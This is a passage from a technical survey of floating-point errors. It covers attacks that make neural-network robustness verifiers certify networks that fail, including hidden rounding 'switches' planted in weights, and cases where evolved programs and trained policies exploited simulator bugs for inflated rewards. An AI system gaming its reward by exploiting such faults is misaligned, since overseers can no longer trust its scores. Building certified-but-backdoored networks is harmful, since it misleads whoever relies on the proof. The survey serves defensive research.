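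FPChecker also counts a cancellation as an error even if it does not harm the final result, and it misses some serious losses of accuracy. For a tiny x, log(1 + x) returns 0 because 1 + x rounds to 1, but FPChecker reports no error. Taldir and colleagues left these labels unchanged, so a model loses points for warning about this formula. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict particular events during a calculation, but not that it can predict whether the answer is accurate.

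In a separate test, they planted a fault that produces NaN in LULESH, the fluid simulation used to test Poseidon, and gave the whole file to three Gemini models. All three found a direct 0/0 of the form (a − a)/(a − a). When the zeros came from sums of computed variables, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.0 Flash still identified the NaN, but 2.0 Flash reported a division by zero because it missed that the numerator was also zero.

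A language model can also search over programs instead of inputs. *LLM-Based Program Generation for Triggering Numerical Inconsistencies Across Compilers* (Wang and Rubio-González, 2025) describes LLM4FP, which uses GPT-4.1-mini to write programs meant to give different results under different compilers. The results differed in 26.6% of comparisons, compared with 11.9% for programs from the random generator Varity.

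## Verified neural networks that fail through rounding

Searches for rounding error can also target programs that have a safety proof. A neural network verifier proves that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer. But most verifiers analyze the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds nearly every result. Researchers have found inputs on which the deployed network violates the guarantee, and have built a network that violates it on every image in a test set.

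### What a robustness proof says

An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Changes too small for a person to notice can make many classifiers pick a different class. A robustness proof rules this out for one image x and one radius ε:

every image x′ within distance ε of x gets the same class as x

The distance is usually either the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. An image is robust if the margin stays above zero everywhere within the radius.

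Given enough time, a complete verifier always produces a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster. It computes a lower bound on the margin and certifies the image if that bound is above zero, but the bound is often too low, so the verifier fails to certify some robust images.

A property that holds in real arithmetic can fail when a program rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's value. SoftSign computes x/(|x| + 1), which in real arithmetic never decreases as x grows. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 three floating-point numbers higher, at about 15.00000286, because the denominator there falls halfway between two single-precision numbers and rounds up.

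The order of operations also affects the result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which double precision evaluates 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ to 0 but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 to 2020. Each neuron adds up many products, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders, so a proof that assumes one order may not hold for another.

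### Searching for an input that refutes a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such failures in two small convolutional networks that they had trained to be robust. One classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns robustness verification into an optimization problem and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. It had proved the networks robust on 94.63% of the digits at a radius of 0.1 and 44.73% of the photographs at 2/255.

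The search looks for an image whose proof only just succeeds:

1. Take a test image that MIPVerify has proved robust and darken it by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. Use binary search to find a factor at which the proof succeeds but would fail if the factor were 10⁻⁷ smaller.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within the radius that has the smallest margin. Since the proof barely succeeds, this margin should be tiny.
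3. Run that second image through the deployed network. Change small patches of pixels at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷, and keep every change that lowers the margin and stays within the radius. Go over the image up to 1,000 times.

The last step works because rounding makes the scores fluctuate irregularly when a pixel changes by a millionth or less. The search needs no reference value, because a wrong class on the deployed network is enough to refute the proof.

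Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each data set with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled this out.

| Method of computing convolutions | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
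| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and the search succeeded in half of its 64 cases.

The overall success rate of 26% depended mainly on how small a margin the first two steps could reach. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the deployed network's margin was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ before the third step. In 18 of these, the network already misclassified the image, so no random changes were needed. The largest margin that the third step overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. Most failures started from larger margins, either because the verifier had run out of time or because its arithmetic differed too much from the network's.

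The incomplete verifier CROWN was harder to refute. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its lower bound on the margin is too loose to certify images so close to failure. That looseness also leaves some room for rounding errors.

### Remedies for a complete verifier

An obvious remedy is to verify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the difference covers the rounding error, which depends on the network's weights. They discuss three other approaches:

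- Solve the optimization problem with exact fractions. This is probably too slow, and the proof would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of offered.
- Round every bound in the verifier in the safe direction and add an allowance for the network's own rounding. This takes less computation, but the allowance depends on the implementation. A switch to the Winograd algorithm or to a shorter number format could invalidate the proof.
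- Restrict the network's numbers so that rounding errors can be removed completely. If every neuron's value is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, each exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple gives the exact result.

The third approach makes the deployed network match the verifier's model, but Jia and Rinard note that researchers know much less about training robust networks of this kind.

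### Building a network that misleads the verifier

Zombori and colleagues designed a network around a rounding error instead of searching for an input. One neuron acts as a switch by adding a very large number, subtracting it again and adding 1. The result is 1 if the 1 is added last, but if it is added earlier, rounding removes it and the result is 0. The deployed network adds the 1 last, but the solver behind MIPVerify uses its own order, so the verifier analysed a network whose switch was always off.

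They tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time. They then built the switch into an existing MNIST classifier, so that a slight change to one corner pixel made the network output the wrong digit. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were not robust, the same figure as for the original classifier, when the correct figure was 100%.

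Ordinary testing found failures that the proof missed. Of two standard attack methods, which run the network on many slightly altered images, one succeeded on more than 30% of the images and the other on more than 90%. But when Zombori and colleagues made the switch depend on a more complicated pattern of pixels, neither attack found it.

In less systematic tests, the same idea also worked against three other verifiers, Neurify, nnenum and RefinePoly. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly, a method designed to allow for floating-point error, with the kind of solver that MIPVerify uses. It wrongly declared 33 of 980 images safe. A fourth verifier, ReluVal, gave the right answer on the simple version of the network but could not process the classifier.

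The proposed defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The classifier's accuracy stays at 98.11%, but the two large numbers no longer cancel exactly. They leave a remainder of around ten million, which makes the 1 negligible. About half the time the remainder is negative and the switch never turns on. Otherwise the switch still works, but its effect no longer depends on the order of addition, so the verifier can detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify found the problem for 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues suggest approving the altered network instead of the original, because the approval is then valid even if the change has disabled the switch. They expect other numerical attacks to get around this defence.

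Jia and Rinard's attack does not change the network, so it has to search for an input whose margin is smaller than an ordinary rounding error. In the other attack, the attacker supplies the weights and can make the rounding error as large as the signal, so almost any input will work.

A network's designer can also hide a tiny margin between two scores by scaling them up. Jia and Rinard built a second network, meant to mislead CROWN, whose two scores are 0 and 10⁻⁷ in exact arithmetic, but rounding can lift the first above the second. Multiplying both by 10⁷ changes the exact scores to 0 and 1 and enlarges the rounding error by the same factor.

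### Does a cautious certifier absorb the error?

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes a 2025 attack triggered by the computing environment rather than by an input. The network misbehaves only on a machine that uses a particular precision or adds numbers in a particular order. A verifier that is correct about the real-number network will still approve it.

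Murray tested whether a conservative method could tolerate such differences. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L · d. A certifier can therefore approve an image if its margin is greater than L · ε. The true change is usually much smaller, so most approved images have a larger margin than they need. Murray chose a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct, so the network's rounding was the only source of error.

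A search near the boundary between classes still found 30 false certificates for each of three ordinary networks. In single precision, the radii were between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, at least 70,000 times smaller than researchers normally use for these networks. At the normal radii, Murray searched around every certified test image and found no failures.

Murray then altered the weights so that the network adds a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But single-precision numbers near a million are 0.06 apart, so the small values that distinguish the classes lose most of their digits, and the rounding error remains after the subtraction. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

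| Network | Normal radius | False certificates, original weights | False certificates, altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | none found | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | none found | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | none found | 370 (7.9%) |

The percentages are shares of the certified images, and the true percentages may be higher because the search can miss failures. The certifier could not distinguish the two versions of a network, because they differ only in their rounding errors.

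### Proofs for the arithmetic that the network uses

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray's own certifier keeps the constant for the real-number network and subtracts separate limits on the rounding error. It certifies an image if

computed margin − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

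where E₁ limits the error in the margin at the image itself and E₂ limits it anywhere within the radius. The argument needs both because it goes from the computed margin at x to the exact one, then to the exact margin at x′, and from there to the computed margin at x′.

The certifier computes these limits layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by a known factor and adds rounding error of its own. The certifier also checks that no value can overflow. The limits hold for any order of addition, which covers one of the triggers in the 2025 attack. If the developer can test the network before deployment, a double-precision run replaces some of the worst-case estimates with measurements.

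This certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray found. It certified nothing on the altered networks at the normal radii, which is safe but means it cannot confirm any image that is robust.

The drawback for ordinary networks is that the certifier approves fewer images. The table gives the percentage of test images that each tool certified and the network classified correctly. DeepPoly is part of ERAN, the only other public verifier Murray knew of that accounts for floating-point error and handles networks of this size.

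| Test set | Murray, real numbers | Murray, single precision | Murray, with measurements | DeepPoly, real numbers | DeepPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
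| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

On four of the five test sets, Murray's certifier lost at most three percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it lost 19, and measurements recovered more than half of that. CIFAR-10 images have more pixels and a smaller radius, so the rounding error is larger relative to the change the certifier has to allow for. Network size does not explain the loss, because the network for the 62-class test has the same hidden layers and lost less than one point.

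DeepPoly lost far more on most of the test sets, even though Murray's version of it leaves out some of the single-precision rounding. ERAN's own single-precision mode certified almost nothing except on MNIST. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while DeepPoly took 92 to 547 on a GPU. But the comparison favors Murray's method because all of these networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants. DeepPoly might do relatively better on other networks.

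### What most verifiers still assume

Few other tools account for rounding in the deployed network. Murray lists FMIPVerify, which its developers tested on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Murray also lists several methods that translate the network into C and check it with a general software verifier. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 problems, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the problems and a wrong one for 3%.

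*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven verifiers. According to Murray, five of them, including the top two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT came third, and its developers say it maintains floating-point soundness. Murray cites it for protecting the verifier's own calculations, which does not by itself cover rounding in the network.

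Rounding errors in a verifier's own calculations can invalidate its guarantees. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports misclassified inputs inside certified radii even for linear models, where the radius has an exact formula. It proposes interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which makes the computed radius slightly too small instead of slightly too large.

Another option is to make every machine perform the same operations in the same order, so that a proof for one applies to all. *TAO* (2025) notes that such systems run more slowly and take engineering effort. Its own method allows small differences between machines and checks that each operation's result stays within a set tolerance.

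### When a hairline failure matters

For ordinary single-precision networks, the known failures occur only at very small margins. An attacker gains little from them, because an image just outside the certified radius could also fool the network and would look the same. The failures matter more if a system relies on the certificate itself, for example by accepting without further review any input that passes the check. An attacker who can choose the input can then target the rare cases where the certificate is wrong.

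The failures become large when the weights come from an untrusted source. A company that accepts outside networks based on a robustness proof could approve one that fails on every input, as Zombori and colleagues' classifier did. Checking test accuracy would not reveal the problem, since their network and Murray's altered ones scored almost as well as the originals.

Lower precision also makes ordinary networks more vulnerable. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, up to a few per cent of the normal radii. Neither Murray's certifier nor DeepPoly could certify any image in this format. Murray's limits on rounding error become useless once a layer has about 2,000 inputs, and the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits that is common in AI hardware, they become useless at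 256 inputs. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in single precision, which should keep the actual errors much smaller. Murray's analysis does not yet cover such chips.

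## Policy optimizers in simulators compared with error-search tools

The tools described so far look for numerical errors on purpose. Training an agent's policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions, can uncover one by accident if the error inflates the simulated reward. Researchers have documented several such cases, though most involve faults other than rounding.

### The aircraft brake

*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes an experiment that used genetic programming, a genetic algorithm whose candidates are programs, to evolve controllers for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. An incoming plane hooks onto a cable that unwinds from two drums, and the controller brakes the drums. Each program ran once for every 10 metres of cable and set the brake pressure for the next 10. The simulator gave penalty points if the plane stopped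 too late, or if the forces on the cable, the pilot or the aircraft's hook exceeded their limits. A perfect controller would score zero. Each run evolved 1,000 programs for 200 generations and tested them on 25 landings each, or about five million landings per run.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The programs reportedly exploited a loophole in the force calculation by creating a force so large that the number overflowed and "rolled over" to zero, so the simulator registered no stress on the plane or the pilot.

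Feldt's own earlier account, in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002), is different. It says that the programs returned NaN at a particular point in the simulation, which the simulator did not handle correctly. This fits floating-point arithmetic better, because a floating-point number that overflows becomes infinity rather than wrapping round to zero, as an integer can. The two accounts may still describe the same chain of events, because an overflow can lead to NaN, for example through ∞ − ∞.

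Any comparison with NaN is false, which probably explains the perfect scores. If the simulator checked whether the force exceeded the limit, a force of NaN would pass. Capping the brake pressure might not have helped, since a rule such as "if the pressure is above the maximum, set it to the maximum" also leaves NaN unchanged.

Soon every program in the population used the exploit. Feldt found the fault by tracing one simulated landing, repaired the simulator, checked it for similar faults and started again. In the published results, the best of 80 evolved controllers failed on 3.9% of 10,000 test landings and the average controller failed on 13%, so the early near-perfect scores were a good sign of a fault.

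### Time steps and collisions

Lehman and colleagues also describe how Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control systems of virtual creatures. Sims first calculated their movements with Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during each step. This worked well for slow movements, but some creatures learned to swim at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts.

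A simple example shows where the extra speed can come from. Take a body part that swings back and forth with angular frequency ω. If x is its position, v its velocity and h the time step, Euler's method calculates

new x = x + h · v

new v = v − h · ω² · x

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Inserting the new values gives

new energy = (1 + ω²h²) × old energy

In reality the energy would stay constant. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings once every two seconds gains about 10% in energy each second, while one that swings five times a second multiplies its energy by about 12,000 each second. Drag from the water would limit the effect, but faster twitching is clearly an advantage.

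Rounding does not cause this energy gain. A high-precision run would take the same time steps and gain the same energy, so shadow execution would not reveal the fault. A search would have to compare the simulation with one that uses shorter steps, or check whether energy is conserved.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a collision bug. When they knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way, the simulator threw them into the air. In later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the time step and the collision code together caused a similar fault. Their simulator used longer time steps for soft robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them out, and the added energy let the robots vibrate across the ground.

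Of these four exploits, only Feldt's involves a floating-point fault, and that was an unhandled exception, not an ordinary rounding error.

### Reports from 2026

Recent reports from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, show a similar pattern. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 newer anecdotes from machine learning, including one about hide-and-seek agents that exploited the contact physics of MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator.

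*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a different kind of fault. A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts how a robot will move. The study rebuilt such simulators for the four-legged robot ANYmal D from 10,000 rows of recorded data with no falls. In the simplest of these simulators, policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes when physics equations replaced the network. The failed policies also reached states 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the original authors' policy did. The simulators were wrong in those states because their training data contained no falls, and more precise arithmetic would not have helped.

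*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes something close to Sims's twitching. In a simulator of a robotic fish, a policy with direct control of the motor commanded rapid oscillations that the real motor cannot reproduce. The researchers suggest that a policy will exploit anything its simulator cannot penalize, but acknowledge that their experiments do not prove this. They never ran the unconstrained policy on the physical robot.

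Rounding does appear in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), which lists three things a policy can learn to exploit: false impulses from numerical jitter, objects that overlap, and contacts that stick when they should slide. Which of these a policy can find depends on the time step, the collision shapes, the softness of contacts and the solver's error tolerance. The survey presents this as a general hazard, which is weaker evidence than a traced case like Feldt's.

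### The two kinds of search side by side

| | Error-search tool | Policy optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The program's error, or a proxy such as the condition number | The total reward over an episode |
| Access to code | Usually the source code or a modified program; Xscope needs only the function's signature | Usually only the simulated states and rewards; some simulators also supply gradients |
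| Input domain | Any input in the range the user sets, often all doubles | Only states that the agent's actions can lead to |
| Number of evaluations | 200 per function for LSGA, about 500,000 for ATOMU | About five million landings per run in Feldt's experiment |
| Feedback before success | The error or proxy value of every input, even a harmless one | Only what shows up in the reward |
| Confirming a find | Higher precision or a separate implementation such as mpmath | A more accurate simulator, a real machine, or a person who notices odd behaviour |

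The number of simulator evaluations is growing. According to *Physical AI*, the simulator Isaac Gym runs physics and training on the same GPU, with reported speedups of 100 to 1,000 times over simulation on ordinary processors. Researchers have used it to get four-legged robots walking after minutes of training.

### How training can find a rounding error

Both procedures try a candidate, score it and use the score to choose the next one. They can therefore concentrate on a small region that random tests would almost never reach, and neither requires an explanation of why the score is high there.

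Selection can spread a chance discovery quickly. If one program in Feldt's population had found the exploit and its descendants had doubled in number each generation, they would have filled the population of 1,000 within ten of the 200 generations.

An ordinary rounding error can also raise a reward, at least in a constructed example. Suppose a simulator stores a robot's position in single precision and updates it every millisecond by adding the speed times 0.001 seconds. When the robot is between 8,192 and 16,384 metres from the origin, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.977 millimetres apart.

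| Actual speed | Distance per step before rounding | Distance per step after rounding | Speed across the simulated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 m/s | 0.48 mm | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49 m/s | 0.49 mm | 0.977 mm | 0.977 m/s |
| 1.00 m/s | 1.00 mm | 0.977 mm | 0.977 m/s |
| 1.46 m/s | 1.46 mm | 0.977 mm | 0.977 m/s |
| 1.47 m/s | 1.47 mm | 1.953 mm | 1.953 m/s |

At 0.49 m/s the robot covers twice the distance it should. If the reward is distance minus a penalty for energy use, training will favour 0.49 m/s over 1 m/s, which covers the same distance but uses more energy. An error search would find the same fault by comparing the robot's position with its position in a double-precision run. The loop in function F, which adds small numbers to 8192, goes wrong in the same way.

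### Searching with and without a signal

How much better a guided search does than random testing depends on whether nearby inputs give it a signal. Suppose an error occurs only in a region that fills one billionth of the range. The chance that at least one of a million random states falls in it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. An even chance would take 693 million states.

Suppose a search halves the range in each round, tests ten random states in each half and keeps the half with the larger error. For simplicity, assume that the region never straddles a midpoint. After 30 rounds, or 600 tests, the range is about as small as the region.

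| Search | Tests | Chance of reaching the region |
|---|---|---|
| Random states | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Halving, always keeps the right half | 600 | practically 100% |
| Halving, keeps the right half 90% of the time | 600 | 4% |
| Halving, no signal | 1,000,000 | at most 0.1% |

A fairly unreliable signal is still very useful. If the search has a 90% chance of choosing the correct half in each round, it needs about 24 attempts on average, or 14,000 tests. Without a signal, every state outside the region looks the same, so the search chooses halves at random. Each test is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the original range, and a million tests hit the region 0.001 times on average, the same as random draws. The chance of at least one hit is lower than for random draws, because a search that gets close by chance will usually hit the region several times.

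The search that evolved Sims's creatures had a signal to follow, because twitching slightly faster gave a creature slightly more energy. Feldt's search probably had no signal before the first NaN, but it had a large target because many different programs can produce NaN. A narrow error peak next to a function's zero provides neither a signal nor a large target. ATOMU finds such peaks because the condition number rises towards them, but a reward contains no such information unless the error itself affects it.

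Training can partly make up for a missing signal with more trials. A billion independent random states would have a 63% chance of hitting the region at least once, but the policy also has to learn to repeat the hit. Genetic programming can copy a successful program exactly, whereas most reinforcement learning methods only make the successful actions somewhat more likely, and the policy can easily miss a narrow region the next time.

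### Where the comparison breaks down

An error helps a policy only if it raises the reward. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports an error that lowers it. In benchmarks that use the physics simulator PhysX, a policy often put an object in the right place, but the contact solver then ejected it and the benchmark recorded a failure. The study traced this to a fixed threshold in the collision detection, and a smaller threshold removed the fault. An error-search tool would give such a state a high score, while training would steer the policy away from it. Many other errors don't affect the reward, such as a wrong digit in the position of an object that the task never uses.

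The policy must also be able to reach the state. The robot in the constructed example has to be more than 8 kilometres from the origin. If it starts 10 metres away, neighbouring representable positions are less than a thousandth of a millimetre apart, and the error at 0.49 m/s is below 0.1%. A ten-second episode would not take it far enough. An error-search tool with the full range of positions as its domain would report the fault anyway, as Ariadne did when it reported exceptions in internal GSL functions on inputs the library never uses. Feldt's programs were unusually free of this constraint because they could return NaN directly to the simulator.

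Many training methods add random variation to the agent's actions so that it tries new things, and this noise can make a narrow exploit useless. If an action must lie within a window of width 10⁻⁹ to trigger an error, and the variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, a policy that aims at the exact centre of the window would hit it only about once in 25 million tries. A bonus of 1,000 points would then add 0.00004 points to the average reward, far too little to affect training noticeably. The speed exploit would still work, because rounding adds distance at any speed between 0.49 and 0.97 m/s. The policy would only need to aim far enough above 0.49 m/s that random variation rarely takes the speed below that threshold.

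A simulator can also be noisy itself. *PhysLDM* (2026) describes dropping a soft tennis racket onto the ground five times with identical inputs on the same GPU. The results can differ because the GPU adds numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *GPUSimBench* (2026) traces differences between parallel simulations in Isaac Lab and ManiSkill to the same cause. These differences build up when many contacts occur, since rounding can change which contacts the solver handles first or when it stops. An exploit that depends on the last digit of one number may therefore work in one run and fail in the next. Feldt's NaN does not depend on the last digit, so rounding changes would hardly affect it.

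Most error-search tools run a function once and ignore errors below a threshold such as 0.1%, but a simulator feeds each result into the next step, so a small error can grow over a long simulation. If the error grows by 23% per step, a single-precision rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 80 steps. An error these tools would ignore could therefore determine whether a robot falls.

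However, it is hard for a policy to benefit from an error that grows like this, because the result is nearly unpredictable. Errors that always push in the same direction are the most useful to it. If 10,000 steps each add an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ with a random sign, the total is typically around 6 × 10⁻⁶. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁴. Euler's method adds energy to a swinging part at every step, whereas rounding errors usually have mixed signs. The robot 8 kilometres from the origin is an exception because every step at the same speed rounds in the same direction.

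Rounding can also misdirect training without giving the policy any advantage. Some simulators give the optimizer gradients, which measure how a small change in each action would affect the result. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) found that in single precision, small changes in the rounded states substantially altered the gradient's direction after about 80 steps in its test system. The gradient's size looked normal, so checking size alone would have missed the problem. The study recommends comparing the gradient with one calculated in higher precision, and using shorter sequences if the two disagree. A changed direction does not prove that training has stopped working, which the study treats as a separate question.

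### An experiment to test the comparison

A direct test would run an error search on a simulator and then see whether training moves policies towards the states it found. It could work like this:

1. Choose a simulator that gives identical results every time, and build a single-precision and a double-precision version. Use the same time step and the same number of solver iterations in both, so that they differ only in rounding.
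2. Search over sequences of actions from the normal starting states. Every state found this way is one that a policy can reach.
3. For each sequence, compare the rewards that the two versions give over the next 20 steps or so. Over much longer stretches, the two simulations may drift too far apart for the comparison to mean much.
4. Make one list of regions where rounding raises the reward and another where it lowers it. For each region, find a control region with about the same double-precision reward but little rounding error.
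5. Train new policies with many random seeds in both versions, without giving the training procedure any information from the search.
6. At regular intervals, measure how often each policy visits the regions on the lists and the control regions.

Training moves policies towards high rewards anyway, so an increase in visits would prove little without the controls. If the comparison holds, policies trained in single precision should visit the regions with inflated rewards increasingly often compared with their controls, and should avoid the regions where rounding lowers the reward. Policies trained in double precision should show neither effect. Repeating the training with more random variation in the actions would show how wide a region has to be for a policy to exploit it.

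The experiment also needs a fault that the researchers know a policy can exploit, such as a robot that starts 9 kilometres from the origin. If training missed that fault, a negative result elsewhere would be weak evidence that policies cannot exploit rounding error. A third version with a shorter time step would help measure the effect of integration error, which, judging by the documented cases, is probably much larger than that of rounding.

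It is unclear whether anyone has run the whole experiment, but two studies cover parts of it. The ANYmal study measured how far trained policies moved from familiar data into regions where the simulator was wrong. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) searches for the policy with the largest gap between its simulated and real value, then uses that policy to improve the simulator. Both studies deal with learned simulators, whose errors come mainly from the model.

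In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) check whether movements in conventional simulators obey physical laws, such as the conservation of energy. Without added measurement noise, their method identified the violated law for all 15 planted faults. They also compared 350 pairs of releases across 11 training environments and found no evidence that the simulated physics had changed. In Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, drift from numerical integration limited how small a fault the method could detect. In a double pendulum, chaotic growth of small differences limited the comparison between releases. Both problems would also affect the proposed experiment, which is another reason to compare rewards over only a few steps.
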